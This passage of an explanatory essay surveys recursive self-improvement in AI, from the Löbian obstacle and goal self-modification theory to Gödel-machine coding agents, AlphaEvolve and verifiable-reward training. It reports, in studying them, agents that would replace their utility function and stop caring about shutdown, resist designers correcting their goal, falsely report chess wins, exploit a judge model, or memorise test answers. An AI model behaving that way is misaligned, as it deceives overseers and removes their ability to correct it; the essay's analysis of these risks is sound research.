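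MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, connects the problem to the intelligence explosion. If AI systems improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, the result will depend partly on whether the first one reasoned reliably about its later versions. The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty whenever a rewrite would replace its proof searcher. Its optimality theorem would still hold, but the theorem covers only rewrites whose usefulness the machine proves, which may be few.

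### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If A uses T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", and B uses only T, then A can approve B. But B cannot approve a successor that uses T, so its own successor needs a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have only ten generations of descendants. Each generation might be cleverer than its parent in other ways, but it could trust fewer proof systems.

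If an agent trusts its own proof system completely, Löb's theorem makes that system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that every action is safe. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a trade-off in which the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

The procrastination arises when an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and can either press it now or leave it to its successor. The successor will act only if it can prove that someone will press the button. The agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that it can safely leave the job to its successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A deadline would solve this particular problem because the last agent before the deadline couldn't leave the job to a successor, but many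 goals have no deadline.

Other remedies work only in certain environments. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has some convenient properties. Causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) with a particular structure have those properties, but a laboratory or a stock market may not.

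Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement another remedy, model polymorphism, in proof-checking software. According to MIRI's *New paper*, they ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The workshop notes *Vingean Reflection* say the existing solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the button problem, but call them "by no means satisfactory".

An agent can avoid the obstacle by not requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. An agent that reasons this way only has to expect that building its successor will turn out better than not building it, rather than prove that the successor will always act safely.

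Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, so Demski and colleagues set out to prove it. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not want to modify that version when given the chance. The agents they study follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in.

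Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. It assumes that rewards depend only on outward behaviour, not on how the agent thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then behaves in exactly the same way without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. The researchers find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at the start never has to trust a later decision.

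Agents that make one decision at a time are more realistic, but they can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. This agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself. To prove that such agents trust themselves, Demski and colleagues first assume that these failures never occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then look for weaker assumptions.

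The Löbian obstacle is therefore a poor argument against an intelligence explosion. It stops a system that requires proof from approving an equal or stronger successor in the obvious way, but a system that accepts some risk can still approve one. The theorems about self-trust do not support an explosion either. They give conditions under which an agent would not change how it makes decisions, which is useful for safety but doesn't make the agent more capable.

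### When the goal itself can change

A self-rewriting system might also change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would choose to. At every step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use at the next step, so it can make any change to its goal at any time. Real systems have fewer opportunities, but an agent that leaves its goal alone when it can change it freely should also do so when changing it is harder.

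One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible value. Under the new function, every position scores as highly as a win, even one where the agent has been checkmated. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Suppose each step counts 90% as much as the one before. If the agent expects to average 0.6 per step by playing chess, its total is 6. With the constant function, which gives 1 at every step, the total is 10, and no way of playing chess can beat that. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing to the constant function is always optimal for this kind of agent. Afterwards it may care only about surviving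 to keep receiving that utility, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does later. It expects to keep playing good chess whether or not it types the command to modify itself, so it is indifferent to the choice and might damage itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its altered self would behave. That future self would have no reason to choose good moves and would win fewer games. This is worse by the agent's present utility function, so it leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself.

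Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value. The later theorem also covers agents that choose freely between equally good options, so it rules out harmful changes that only appear equally good.

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues show that this holds only if the system can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. Intelligence might provide the foresight, but the hedonistic agent shows that an intelligent system won't necessarily judge those effects by its present goal.

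The realistic agent will not edit its utility function, but it might still edit the chess program to report wins that never happened. If the designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop itself from exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the reward it expects. Exploration can reveal that the agent's picture of the world is wrong, so a person might call it an improvement, but an agent confident in that picture could reject it.

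### Successors an AI might refuse to build

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion, and one possible motive for stopping is goal preservation. An AI that cares about its goal but cannot tell whether its successor will share it is in much the same position as people who worry about building AI, and it might decide not to build the successor.

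How much risk an AI would accept in building a successor depends on how well it is already doing. Suppose it expects to achieve 90% of what it wants by itself, while a successor with the same goal would achieve 99% and one with a different goal would achieve none of it. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of a changed goal is below about 9%. But if the AI expects to achieve only 1% by itself and a successor with the same goal would achieve 10%, it should accept up to a 90% chance. An AI with an ambitious goal that it can barely advance may therefore take enormous risks.

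The argument applies only to systems that have lasting goals, understand what building a successor would do to them, and can decide whether to build one. At present, AI companies decide whether to train the next model. An AI that had the choice might expect a rival's system to go ahead anyway, which would give it less reason to refuse.

A self-improving AI could also build specialists that it doesn't have to trust very much. A system that only writes mathematical proofs is fairly safe to rely on for that purpose, because a simple program can check each proof however the system found it. A successor that runs a company or negotiates treaties is much harder to check. A cautious AI might therefore produce a series of specialised systems even if it knew how to build a general one.

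### Better for a goal and better as such

Even a perfect test for accepting rewrites would not guarantee that a system became more intelligent. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because thinking only slows it down. This rewrite is globally optimal in his sense, although most people would say it made the machine less intelligent.

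The goal also affects what kind of system the machine becomes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the task is to prove or disprove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is larger the sooner the machine finishes. In another, a robot has to find hidden petrol depots before its tank runs dry, and the reward is proportional to how long it lasts. Two machines could start with the same problem solver and proof searcher, differing only in their goals and what they know about their tasks, and each could improve at its own task without getting better at the other's.

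A broader goal would favour a more general system, but someone still has to decide what it covers. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, define a "Gödel agent" as the most flexible and self-improving agent, one that scores well across many environments. Their definition depends on which agents are compared, in which environments and over what time horizon. The horizon matters because some improvements take a long time to produce a benefit. Spending ten years building faster hardware might make sense for a machine that will run for a hundred years, but not for one with five years left.

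Whether a change is an improvement can depend on the choice of environments. Suppose a rewrite raises a system's success rate at proving theorems from 50% to 90% but lowers its rate at diagnosing illness from 80% to 60%. If half of its tasks are theorems and half are diagnoses, its average rises from 65% to 75%, and the system should keep the rewrite. If nine in ten tasks are diagnoses, its average falls from 77% to 63%, and the system should reject the rewrite.

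A hospital and a mathematics department could test the same rewrite of an AI system, reach opposite conclusions about whether it is better, and both be right for their own mix of tasks. Universal measures of intelligence are attempts to find a mix that everyone should use. Unless one of them succeeds, "better" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen a goal and a set of environments.

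## What self-modifying programs have achieved in experiments

Working self-rewriting programs judge each edit by its score on test tasks rather than by a proof that it helps. These scores are noisy, so a lucky result can look like an improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate what happens when a program keeps every edit that beats its current score but none of the edits helps. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the program accepts about four of the first 99 edits, and its score rises by about 2.5 times the typical random error in one measurement. A gain is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless it is larger than this or also appears on new tasks.

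### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Much of the later work builds on a system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. An *archive* stores this agent and its descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
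2. Following a procedure that people wrote, the parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

This acceptance test is lenient. An agent that scores worse than its parent stays in the archive, though its low score makes it less likely to become a parent itself. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

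After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Gains this large can't be luck alone, though luck probably inflated the scores during the search. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark.

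The new features were ones a software engineer might have chosen. For example, the agent gained a tool for viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and it began attempting a task several times and making another model call to choose the best attempt. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so all of the improvement came from the harness.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one comparison, the original agent made every edit, even after the search had found better agents. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, there was no archive and each edit built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both alternatives on each benchmark. The first comparison matters more for an intelligence explosion because it suggests that the improved agents were also more useful editors.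 A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would bring further improvement.

### A high score does not guarantee good descendants

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption is often wrong. Their system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about *clades*, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Here, a clade is an agent and all the agents descended from it.

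An agent's *clade-level metaproductivity* (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends. For an agent a, this is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where the maximum covers every agent a′ in the final clade of a, U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves, and E is an average over the ways the search might go. It depends partly on how the search chooses parents and how much time remains, so it isn't a property of the agent alone.

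Nobody knows this value while the search is running, so the Huxley machine estimates it as the proportion of successful attempts in the pooled test results of the whole clade. It then chooses parents at random, favouring those with high estimates.

Suppose that agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and agent B solves 8. A's two children solve 8 and 7 of the 20 tasks, and B's two children solve 11 each. A still has the highest score, at 60%, so a search that always edits the top scorer will edit A again. But A's clade (A and its descendants) has solved only 27 of 60 tasks, or 45%, while B's has solved 30, or 50%. B's children have no descendants yet, so their clade estimates are just their own scores of 55%, the highest of all. The Huxley machine will probably edit one of them.

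Suppose searches from this point ended, on average, with a best score of 62% in A's clade and 75% in B's. Those averages would be the two agents' metaproductivities. B would tend to produce better descendants, even though A would be the better coder now. This could happen if A had learned a trick that suited the test tasks, while B had gained a tool that its descendants used to check their own edits.

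Wang and colleagues examined finished searches and compared the measure each system used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. For the Darwin machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. They also tested the system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which rates agents on score, cost and speed and always lets the top-rated one make the next edit. Its correlations were 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. Squaring these correlations shows that the measures accounted for only about 7% to 19% of the variation in the best descendants' scores.

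The clade estimates did much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Unlike the other measures, they use results from descendants, which gave them an advantage, although the researchers left out the results most closely tied to the outcome.

Choosing parents this way also produced slightly better agents. Both machines started at 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. After the same number of test attempts, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley machine used less than half the computer time (517 processor-hours against 1,231), but some of that saving came from running edits and tests in parallel.

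*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the same pattern. The researchers formed four groups of four evolved agents and used the same procedure to produce three children from each agent. In every group, the highest-scoring agent's children improved less on average than those of another agent. The study measured improvement from the parent's own score, so the children of strong parents had less room to improve.

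On coding tasks, the usual rules for choosing parents picked the best one 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. On customer-service tasks for a bank, they picked the best one only 9% to 18% of the time. A high score may therefore be a more useful guide when the test tasks resemble editing code.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoided this problem in theory because its proofs had to account for all later rewrites. The Huxley machine instead estimates the value of those rewrites.

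### What "a better self-improver" could mean

Given these results, "a better self-improver" could mean an agent that scores higher, has better descendants, or makes better edits to any program it receives. Good descendants don't prove that an agent is a good editor, because it may have started with code that was easy to improve. For example, if an early agent adds 1 point to a well-tuned program and a later agent adds 8 points to a program with an obvious fault, the later agent might be no better at editing.

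A fair test of whether a system has produced a better improver gives the earlier and later agents the same program to work on and the same budget. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement and claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had run this test. The Darwin machine's comparison runs don't meet this standard, because the improving editor and the original editor soon had different programs to work on. The runs show that letting the editor change during a run helped, but they don't show that a late editor would beat an early one on the same code.

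*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that self-improvement can accelerate only if the agents it discovers are better at driving the process than the agent that discovered them. Its "ignition test" compared a discovered agent with the original human-designed one. Each tried to improve the same starting agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. Chen and colleagues reported final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 and called the result inconclusive. However, the discovered agent reached its final range in about 20 steps, while the human-designed one took about 40. If that difference held up in more runs, self-improvement would be getting faster without reaching a higher level.

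### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin machine could not edit the procedure each parent used to choose its next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a *task agent*, which does the work that the benchmark scores, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program, including its own code. In the main experiments, the language model and the rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stayed fixed.

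This should matter most outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code. The researchers tried two such fields in the same runs. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's task during the search was walking, but the final test was to raise its body as high as possible, which rewards jumping.

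The table gives the median of five runs on tasks not used in the search, with single reference scores for the starting agent and the human-designed solutions.

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
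| Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine adapted to each field by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Removing either self-improvement or the archive made the results significantly worse. But the zeros in paper review exaggerate the gain. The starting agent scored nothing because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to use that format. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin machine was not statistically significant. A cautious interpretation is that the hyperagents adapted themselves to each new field, which people would otherwise have had to do.

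On Polyglot, they did about as well as the Darwin machine, raising the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%.

The researchers then tested whether skill at making improvements carried over to a new field. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics had to build a program to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent could no longer change itself, and it had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent. Accuracy rose from zero to 0.630, whereas the original meta agent's median gain was zero.

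Chen and colleagues had not counted the transfer experiment as a fair test of the improver, because it moved the task agent and the meta agent together. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 reports results for moving each one separately, and the meta agent mattered more. The gain was 0.620 with the evolved meta agent and the original task agent, but only 0.100 with the evolved task agent and the original meta agent.

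This is good evidence that a program can learn something general about improving programs. The evolved meta agents had begun to record scores across generations and keep notes for later ones. One agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, and suggested combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of generation 64. Keeping such records would be useful in almost any field. However, the starting task agent had again failed to answer in the right format, so some of the gain may have come from fixing that.

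The result resembles Chalmers's indirect route to a general explosion, in which a designer doesn't need to be good at a task if it can build a system that is. The evolved task agents scored zero at grading mathematics, but the evolved meta agents could build good graders. This required a separate search and a way to score the graders, using solutions that human experts had already graded. In this case, a general skill at improvement still produced a specialised system.

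There was little sign of compounding. In another experiment, the hyperagents could edit their meta agents for 200 rounds while working on mathematics grading. Those with earlier experience had a head start and reached 0.640, while those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher score was also barely above the 0.630 that the frozen meta agents had reached in 50 rounds. There was room to improve, since a human-designed grader scored 0.670 and a run that started from it reached 0.700. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

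Most of the edits were still poor. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports that, in a typical coding run, 5% of the agents that Hyperagents produced solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks, the threshold for a full evaluation. Adding a program that learned to predict the effects of edits raised that share to 45%. Better ways of choosing edits could make the search much more efficient, even with the same language model.

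### Gains on other tasks

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents better evidence for their edits. In the earlier coding systems, an agent usually edited itself after studying one failed attempt at one task. In this system, it can also compare its attempts at different tasks, which can reveal a recurring fault. It can also compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch, which may have solved it.

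After 24 edits, the Mendel machine raised the score on about 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley machine reached 77.9% from the same start, with the same numbers of edits and test attempts. The Mendel machine reached only 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between branches. Limited resources allowed few repeated runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

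The next table shows how agents from the three Gödel machines performed on coding tasks outside their acceptance tests. The agents made no further edits before taking the new tests. The systems used different language models, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Tasks used in the search | Before and after | Other tasks | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench | 20.0% → 50.0% | Polyglot | 14.2% → 28.9% |
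| Darwin | Polyglot | 14.2% → 30.7% | SWE-bench | 20.0% → 24.5% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% → 61.4% | Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks | 34.8% → 40.1% |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 50.8% → 93.2% | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% → 26.7% |
| Mendel | Polyglot | 50.8% → 93.2% | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% → 55.0% |

All of these gains carried over to some extent, but most shrank. Gains can also disappear. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the agent that the Huxley machine evolved on Polyglot gained 27 points on the tasks used in its search, but its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. Every test in the table is a coding test, so the results don't show whether the agents improved at anything else.

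Average scores also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* gave sixteen evolved agents eight attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Every agent solved some tasks that its starting version had failed, and failed some that its starting version had solved. One hyperagent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10. Some of this is chance, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts might fail all eight next time. But a change that helps with one task can also hurt performance on others, even within the same benchmark.

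In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a measure. This is the version of SWE-bench that the Gödel machines used as one of their main acceptance tests. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). This makes the absolute scores unreliable. The gains are more trustworthy because the agents before and after had the same language model, and therefore the same memory of the problems, though a better harness might also make that memory easier to use. In a test by its researchers, one of the Huxley machine's agents scored 27.0% on a more recent benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

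Improvements to a harness often help other models too. The Darwin machine evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The size of the gain therefore depended heavily on the model.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) attributes a large share of the gains from self-evolving harnesses to better engineering rather than anything recursive. Harness gains can also level off quickly, as they did after two to four rounds in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed much better with the improved harness but did not consistently match the stronger Opus 4.7. Rewriting the code around a model did not fully substitute for a better model, and none of these programs could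 train one.

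## Which parts of an AI system are improved, and for which targets

The self-rewriting coding agents changed only their harnesses. A self-improvement loop can also change the model inside the harness, the data and code that produced the model, or the chips that ran the code. These loops take anywhere from hours to years, and most of them optimise a metric that is a poor measure of intelligence.

### Eight things a loop can change

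In the table, a round means proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. The times are rough, and those for the model itself depend mostly on the size of the trial model the developer trains. A *kernel* is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. The *architecture* is the layout of the mathematical function that makes up the model. *Fine-tuning* is further training that prepares a model for particular kinds of work.

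| What changes | Number to improve | Who or what checks it | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Cost and density of working chips | Measurements of finished chips | Years |
| Chip design | Speed, area and power use | Simulators and verification software, then engineers | Months to years |
| Training code and kernels | Running time | A timer, and a comparison with the old code's output | Hours to days |
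| Architecture | Prediction error for a given amount of compute | Trial training runs | Days to months |
| Training data | Benchmark scores of a model trained on it | Trial training runs | Days to months |
| Fine-tuning | Share of tasks solved, or graders' ratings | Programs, people or other models | Hours to weeks |
| Harness | Benchmark score | Test suites | Hours |
| Organisation of many agents | Score for a given time or budget | The tests used for a single agent | Hours to days |

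The slow rounds at the top of the table limit the fast ones further down, as in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect chip manufacture to dampen self-improvement.

It is often unclear which part of an AI system to change. Suppose an agent keeps misreading dates in spreadsheets. A developer could add an instruction to the harness, which works at once, but the model must read that instruction on every task. Or the developer could train the model on examples of correct dates, which takes longer and may damage other skills. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI, which can combine these methods. It can try a fix in the harness, train the model until it no longer needs the fix, and then delete the fix.

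Reorganising agents to work in parallel may save time, but it can use more tokens (words or pieces of words). Ord estimated that on one security benchmark, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about twice as many as four.

### Efficiency and ability

The numbers near the top of the table mostly measure *efficiency*, the compute or money needed to get a given result, while those near the bottom mostly measure *ability*, the results a system can get at all. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to match a well-known 2012 image classifier has since fallen about threefold a year. A more recent estimate for modern models is sixfold a year.

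A program can become more efficient without becoming more capable. If a model fails all of a hundred hard problems, making it ten times cheaper to run doesn't change that result. If it solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, making ten attempts for the old price of one raises the chance of at least one success to about 65%, provided the attempts are independent. The developer still needs a way to identify the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for a theorem, but there is no comparable check for choosing among ten plans for a peace treaty.

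Developers can also use the savings to train a larger model, which may have new abilities. How much more capable it would be is uncertain, because Thorstad's objection about slow returns to extra compute applies here too.

Gains in efficiency and gains in ability also differ in breadth. A faster kernel reduces the computing time for everything the model does, but does not make the model more capable. A gain in ability is harder to achieve and may apply only to the tasks that the developer measured. A loop that improved only efficiency would therefore affect every field at once, but might not produce a system better than people at any of them.

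### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that improved several parts of the system that produced it. An engineer first gives it instructions, a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is a program that scores other programs. The rest of the workflow, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, runs automatically:

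1. The agent draws earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later changes.

In Google's data centres, a program called Borg assigns jobs to computers. It can leave resources unusable, for example when a computer has run out of memory but still has idle processors. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the computers available for each job, using a simulator of the data centres to score candidate formulas. Google DeepMind reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

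AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

A saving of 1% shortens a 100-day training run by a day. Cutting the time to a third would take about 110 savings of this size. That is conceivable, since Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But AlphaEvolve's gains so far are modest compared with the overall trend in algorithmic efficiency.

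These changes created a feedback loop because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, which can run later versions of AlphaEvolve. They did not make Gemini more capable, because the faster kernel does the same multiplication as the old one and the data centres run the same jobs.

The agent can improve a model's ability when an evaluator measures that ability. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had helped a model for managing electricity grids find workable solutions 88% of the time, up from 14%. It also improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, cutting one type of error by 30%. Both models are specialised and each needed its own evaluator, so the same agent improved them one at a time, much like the indirect route to an explosion in Chalmers's argument.

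Its work on infrastructure had also become routine. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Google was using it regularly to design its next AI chips. Substrate, a chip-making company, used it to make simulations of how light prints circuits onto silicon run several times faster. The self-improvement loop can therefore extend to chip manufacture through software, although factories still have to make the chips.

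### Learning from answers a machine can check

AlphaEvolve leaves the model's weights alone. The main method for changing them with automatic checks is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It works as follows:

1. A developer collects problems with a *verifiable target*, which means that a machine can check whether an attempt succeeds. Examples are equations with known solutions and programming tasks with test suites.
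2. The model makes several different attempts at each problem.
3. A program marks each attempt, usually with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write text like that in the successful attempts.
5. The updated model makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

In a common version, the software compares each mark with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and it doesn't require example solutions.

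One pass through 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, requires 80,000 checks. If each check is a test suite that runs in one second, a thousand computers can finish in 80 seconds. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need nearly seven working years. Checking a new drug might require a clinical trial, and running 80,000 clinical trials is not feasible.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this kind of training with many of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. These fields matter more than most to a self-improvement loop, because much of AI research is writing code. The skills may or may not transfer to work that no machine can check.

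Developers can grade answers in other fields cheaply by using a second model as the judge, but training can teach the first model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the model's accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed the same.

### Where researchers have closed the loop

Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% got their feedback from a target that a machine could check for free, such as a test suite or an answer key. Chen and colleagues found a similar share in a separate census, placing 65 of 90 studies, or 72%, in verifiable domains.

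Tan and colleagues argue that the limit comes from a task's format rather than its subject. Multiple-choice questions about chemistry, for example, are easy to check, unlike new chemistry experiments. They compared six pairs of benchmarks, each made up of a knowledge test and a test of practical work in the same field. Scores on the practical tests were 35 to 83 points lower. These gaps are only a rough guide, because five of the pairs compare results from different systems, some of them old.

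They also ranked 22 domains by how people check practical work in them. The levels of their ladder are:

1. running a test or matching an exact answer;
2. running a simulation;
3. reproducing a published result;
4. carrying out a procedure with laboratory instruments or other equipment;
5. asking experts to judge work that has no definite right answer.

Of the 55 self-improvement loops found in these domains, 53 were at the first three levels. The exceptions were a loop for robots that handle objects and a narrow one for classifying criminal charges. Eight domains had no loop.

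The method of checking predicted where researchers had built loops better than model ability did, although the data give some support to the simpler explanation that researchers build loops where models are already good. On tests of knowledge in economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decisions, models scored between about 68% and 81%, comparable to their scores in domains where loops had worked. But this comparison covers only 17 domains, and the researchers who made it assigned the levels themselves. Academic researchers also have a reason to choose tasks that are cheap to mark, so a missing loop may mean only that nobody has paid for one.

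AI companies have started to pay for reinforcement-learning environments, in which experts turn part of their work into realistic tasks with automatic marking. Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, involved such environments. This work extends what a machine can check, but people have to do much of it separately for each field. If it remains the main way to extend the self-improvement loop, fields will probably join one after another.

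### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A target that a machine can check is usually a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the real goal. Sunehag describes a program that passes a finite set of tests by storing their answers but gives wrong answers on other inputs. In a version of this example with leap years, an apparent improvement can make things worse.

Suppose a program has to determine whether any year is a leap year, and it classifies every year divisible by 4 as one. The tests cover ten years: 1600, 1700, 1800, 1900, 2000, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The program scores 70% because it gets 1700, 1800 and 1900 wrong; most century years are not leap years. A self-improvement loop then finds a replacement that stores the four leap years on the list and returns "no" for every other year. The replacement scores 100%, so the loop keeps it.

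The old program was right about 397 of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000 (99%), but the new one is right about only 304 (76%). The score rose by 30 points while the accuracy it was meant to measure fell by 23. People often call this effect Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

In Sunehag's framework, a search that minimises the work needed to pass the test will choose a program that misses the goal whenever passing the test takes less work than passing it and meeting the goal. Testing on years outside the list would expose the fault here. A sound proof checker would prevent it, provided the statement to be proved specified exactly what the developer wanted. Such a statement is much harder to write for a good medical diagnosis or a fair contract.

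### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Genewein and colleagues answer that it is structural, meaning only that the improvement process acts on itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together, without any program rewriting its own code.

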